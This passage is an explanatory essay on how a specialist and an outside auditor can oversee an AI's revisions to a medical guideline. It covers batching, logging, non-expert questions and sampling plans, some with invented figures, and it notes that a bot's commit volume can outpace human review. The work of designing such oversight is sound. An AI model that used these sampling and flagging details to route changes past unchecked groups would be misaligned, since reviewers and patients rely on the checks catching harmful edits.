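The editing software, not the AI, should compile the list of changes, but the AI should give a short reason for each one and, if the change rests on a fact, quote the exact source passage that supports it. The passage is more useful than the reason because the specialist can check it. Sumner's AI reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it. The specialist can similarly record a first verdict on each change before reading the AI's reason for it.

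If there is no deadline, the author loses little by waiting before judging the AI's revisions. In one small experiment, authors' disadvantage at proofreading their own essays faded after two weeks, though nobody has shown that the same delay helps them judge an AI's revisions.

Small batches also help because an AI can produce revisions faster than one specialist can check them. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that in one month after Bun's port, Bun's bot made 15,800 commits (saved changes) and Sumner made 790. At five minutes each, checking the bot's commits would take 44 hours a day. Bun has other maintainers, and nobody has to read every commit, but far fewer revisions can overwhelm a lone specialist. If the AI proposes 200 revisions in batches of 20, the specialist can correct its instructions after the first batch, before it repeats a mistake in the other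 180. Grouping similar changes, such as all the deletions of "probably", also makes a gradual shift easier to see.

### Questions for people who aren't experts

A librarian who doesn't know whether the urine test should come after one week or two can still answer "Does this trial report a one-week interval, and where?" They can reply yes, no or can't tell, and copy out the relevant sentence. "Does this look right?" is a bad question for them because it invites a guess.

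Some non-experts know more than the specialist about the facts behind a decision. A receptionist at a rural clinic, for example, knows whether test results are still delayed by nine days. But the receptionist can't judge whether a trial was any good, so the specialist still has to do that.

The log should record both versions of each passage, the reason and source, the criterion applied, the verdict and the time. An outsider could then notice forty acceptances in six minutes, or a criterion that appears only when the specialist rejects something. Bun's history is public, so strangers can look for faults without asking Sumner's permission. A hospital may not want to publish its log, but it can keep one that an auditor could read.

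### Twenty hours of an outsider's time

Suppose the hospital can afford 20 hours of an outside expert's time, and the expert takes 15 minutes to check each revision. That is enough for 80 checks, but Judge A in the earlier example accepted 155 revisions, 20 of which were harmful. The figures below, also invented, group the accepted revisions by how much is at stake.

| Kind of change | Accepted | Harmful | Harm from each |
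|---|---|---|---|
| Dose or strength of a recommendation | 30 | 6 | 10 units |
| Other medical content | 50 | 8 | 4 units |
| Wording | 75 | 6 | 1 unit |

The total harm is 98 units. If the outsider recognises every harmful change they check, three ways of spending the 20 hours give these average results:

| Plan | Harmful changes found | Harm prevented | Margin of error for the overall error rate |
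|---|---|---|---|
| 80 at random | 10.3 | 51 units | About 5 percentage points |
| The 80 with the most at stake | 14 | 92 units | No estimate |
| All 30 in the top group and 50 at random from the rest | 11.6 | 75 units | About 5.5 percentage points |

Checking the 80 riskiest changes prevents the most harm, but it can't show how careful the specialist was overall. The outsider would find that 17.5% of those changes were harmful, compared with 13% of all the changes the specialist accepted, and would learn nothing about the other 75.

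The split does allow an estimate. Suppose the outsider finds 6 harmful changes in the top group and 6 among the random 50. The 125 revisions outside the top group would then include about 6/50 × 125 = 15 harmful changes, for a total of 21, or 14% of the accepted revisions. This estimate is almost as precise as one from the fully random plan, because the outsider has checked the whole top group and has to estimate only the rest.

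For a single guideline that the specialist will publish once, checking the riskiest 80 is probably best. If the AI has many more chapters to revise, or a developer wants to train on the verdicts, knowing the error rate is probably worth giving up 17 units of prevented harm.

A simple program, rather than the specialist, should pick out the risky changes by flagging every change to a number, a drug name or a verb such as "offer". A specialist who mistook "offer" for a stylistic improvement on "consider" would put that change in the wording group. The random checks give some protection against whatever the program misses. Software should also draw the random sample, after the specialist has finished judging.

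If the outsider needs five of the 20 hours to learn the guideline, they can check only 60 revisions, still enough for the top group and 30 others. They won't see the 45 revisions the specialist rejected unless the hospital reserves some checks for them.

Before the outsider starts, the hospital should also decide what would count as a bad result. For example, if more than 8 of the 50 chosen at random are harmful, the hospital could restore the guideline's original wording wherever nobody has checked the change.
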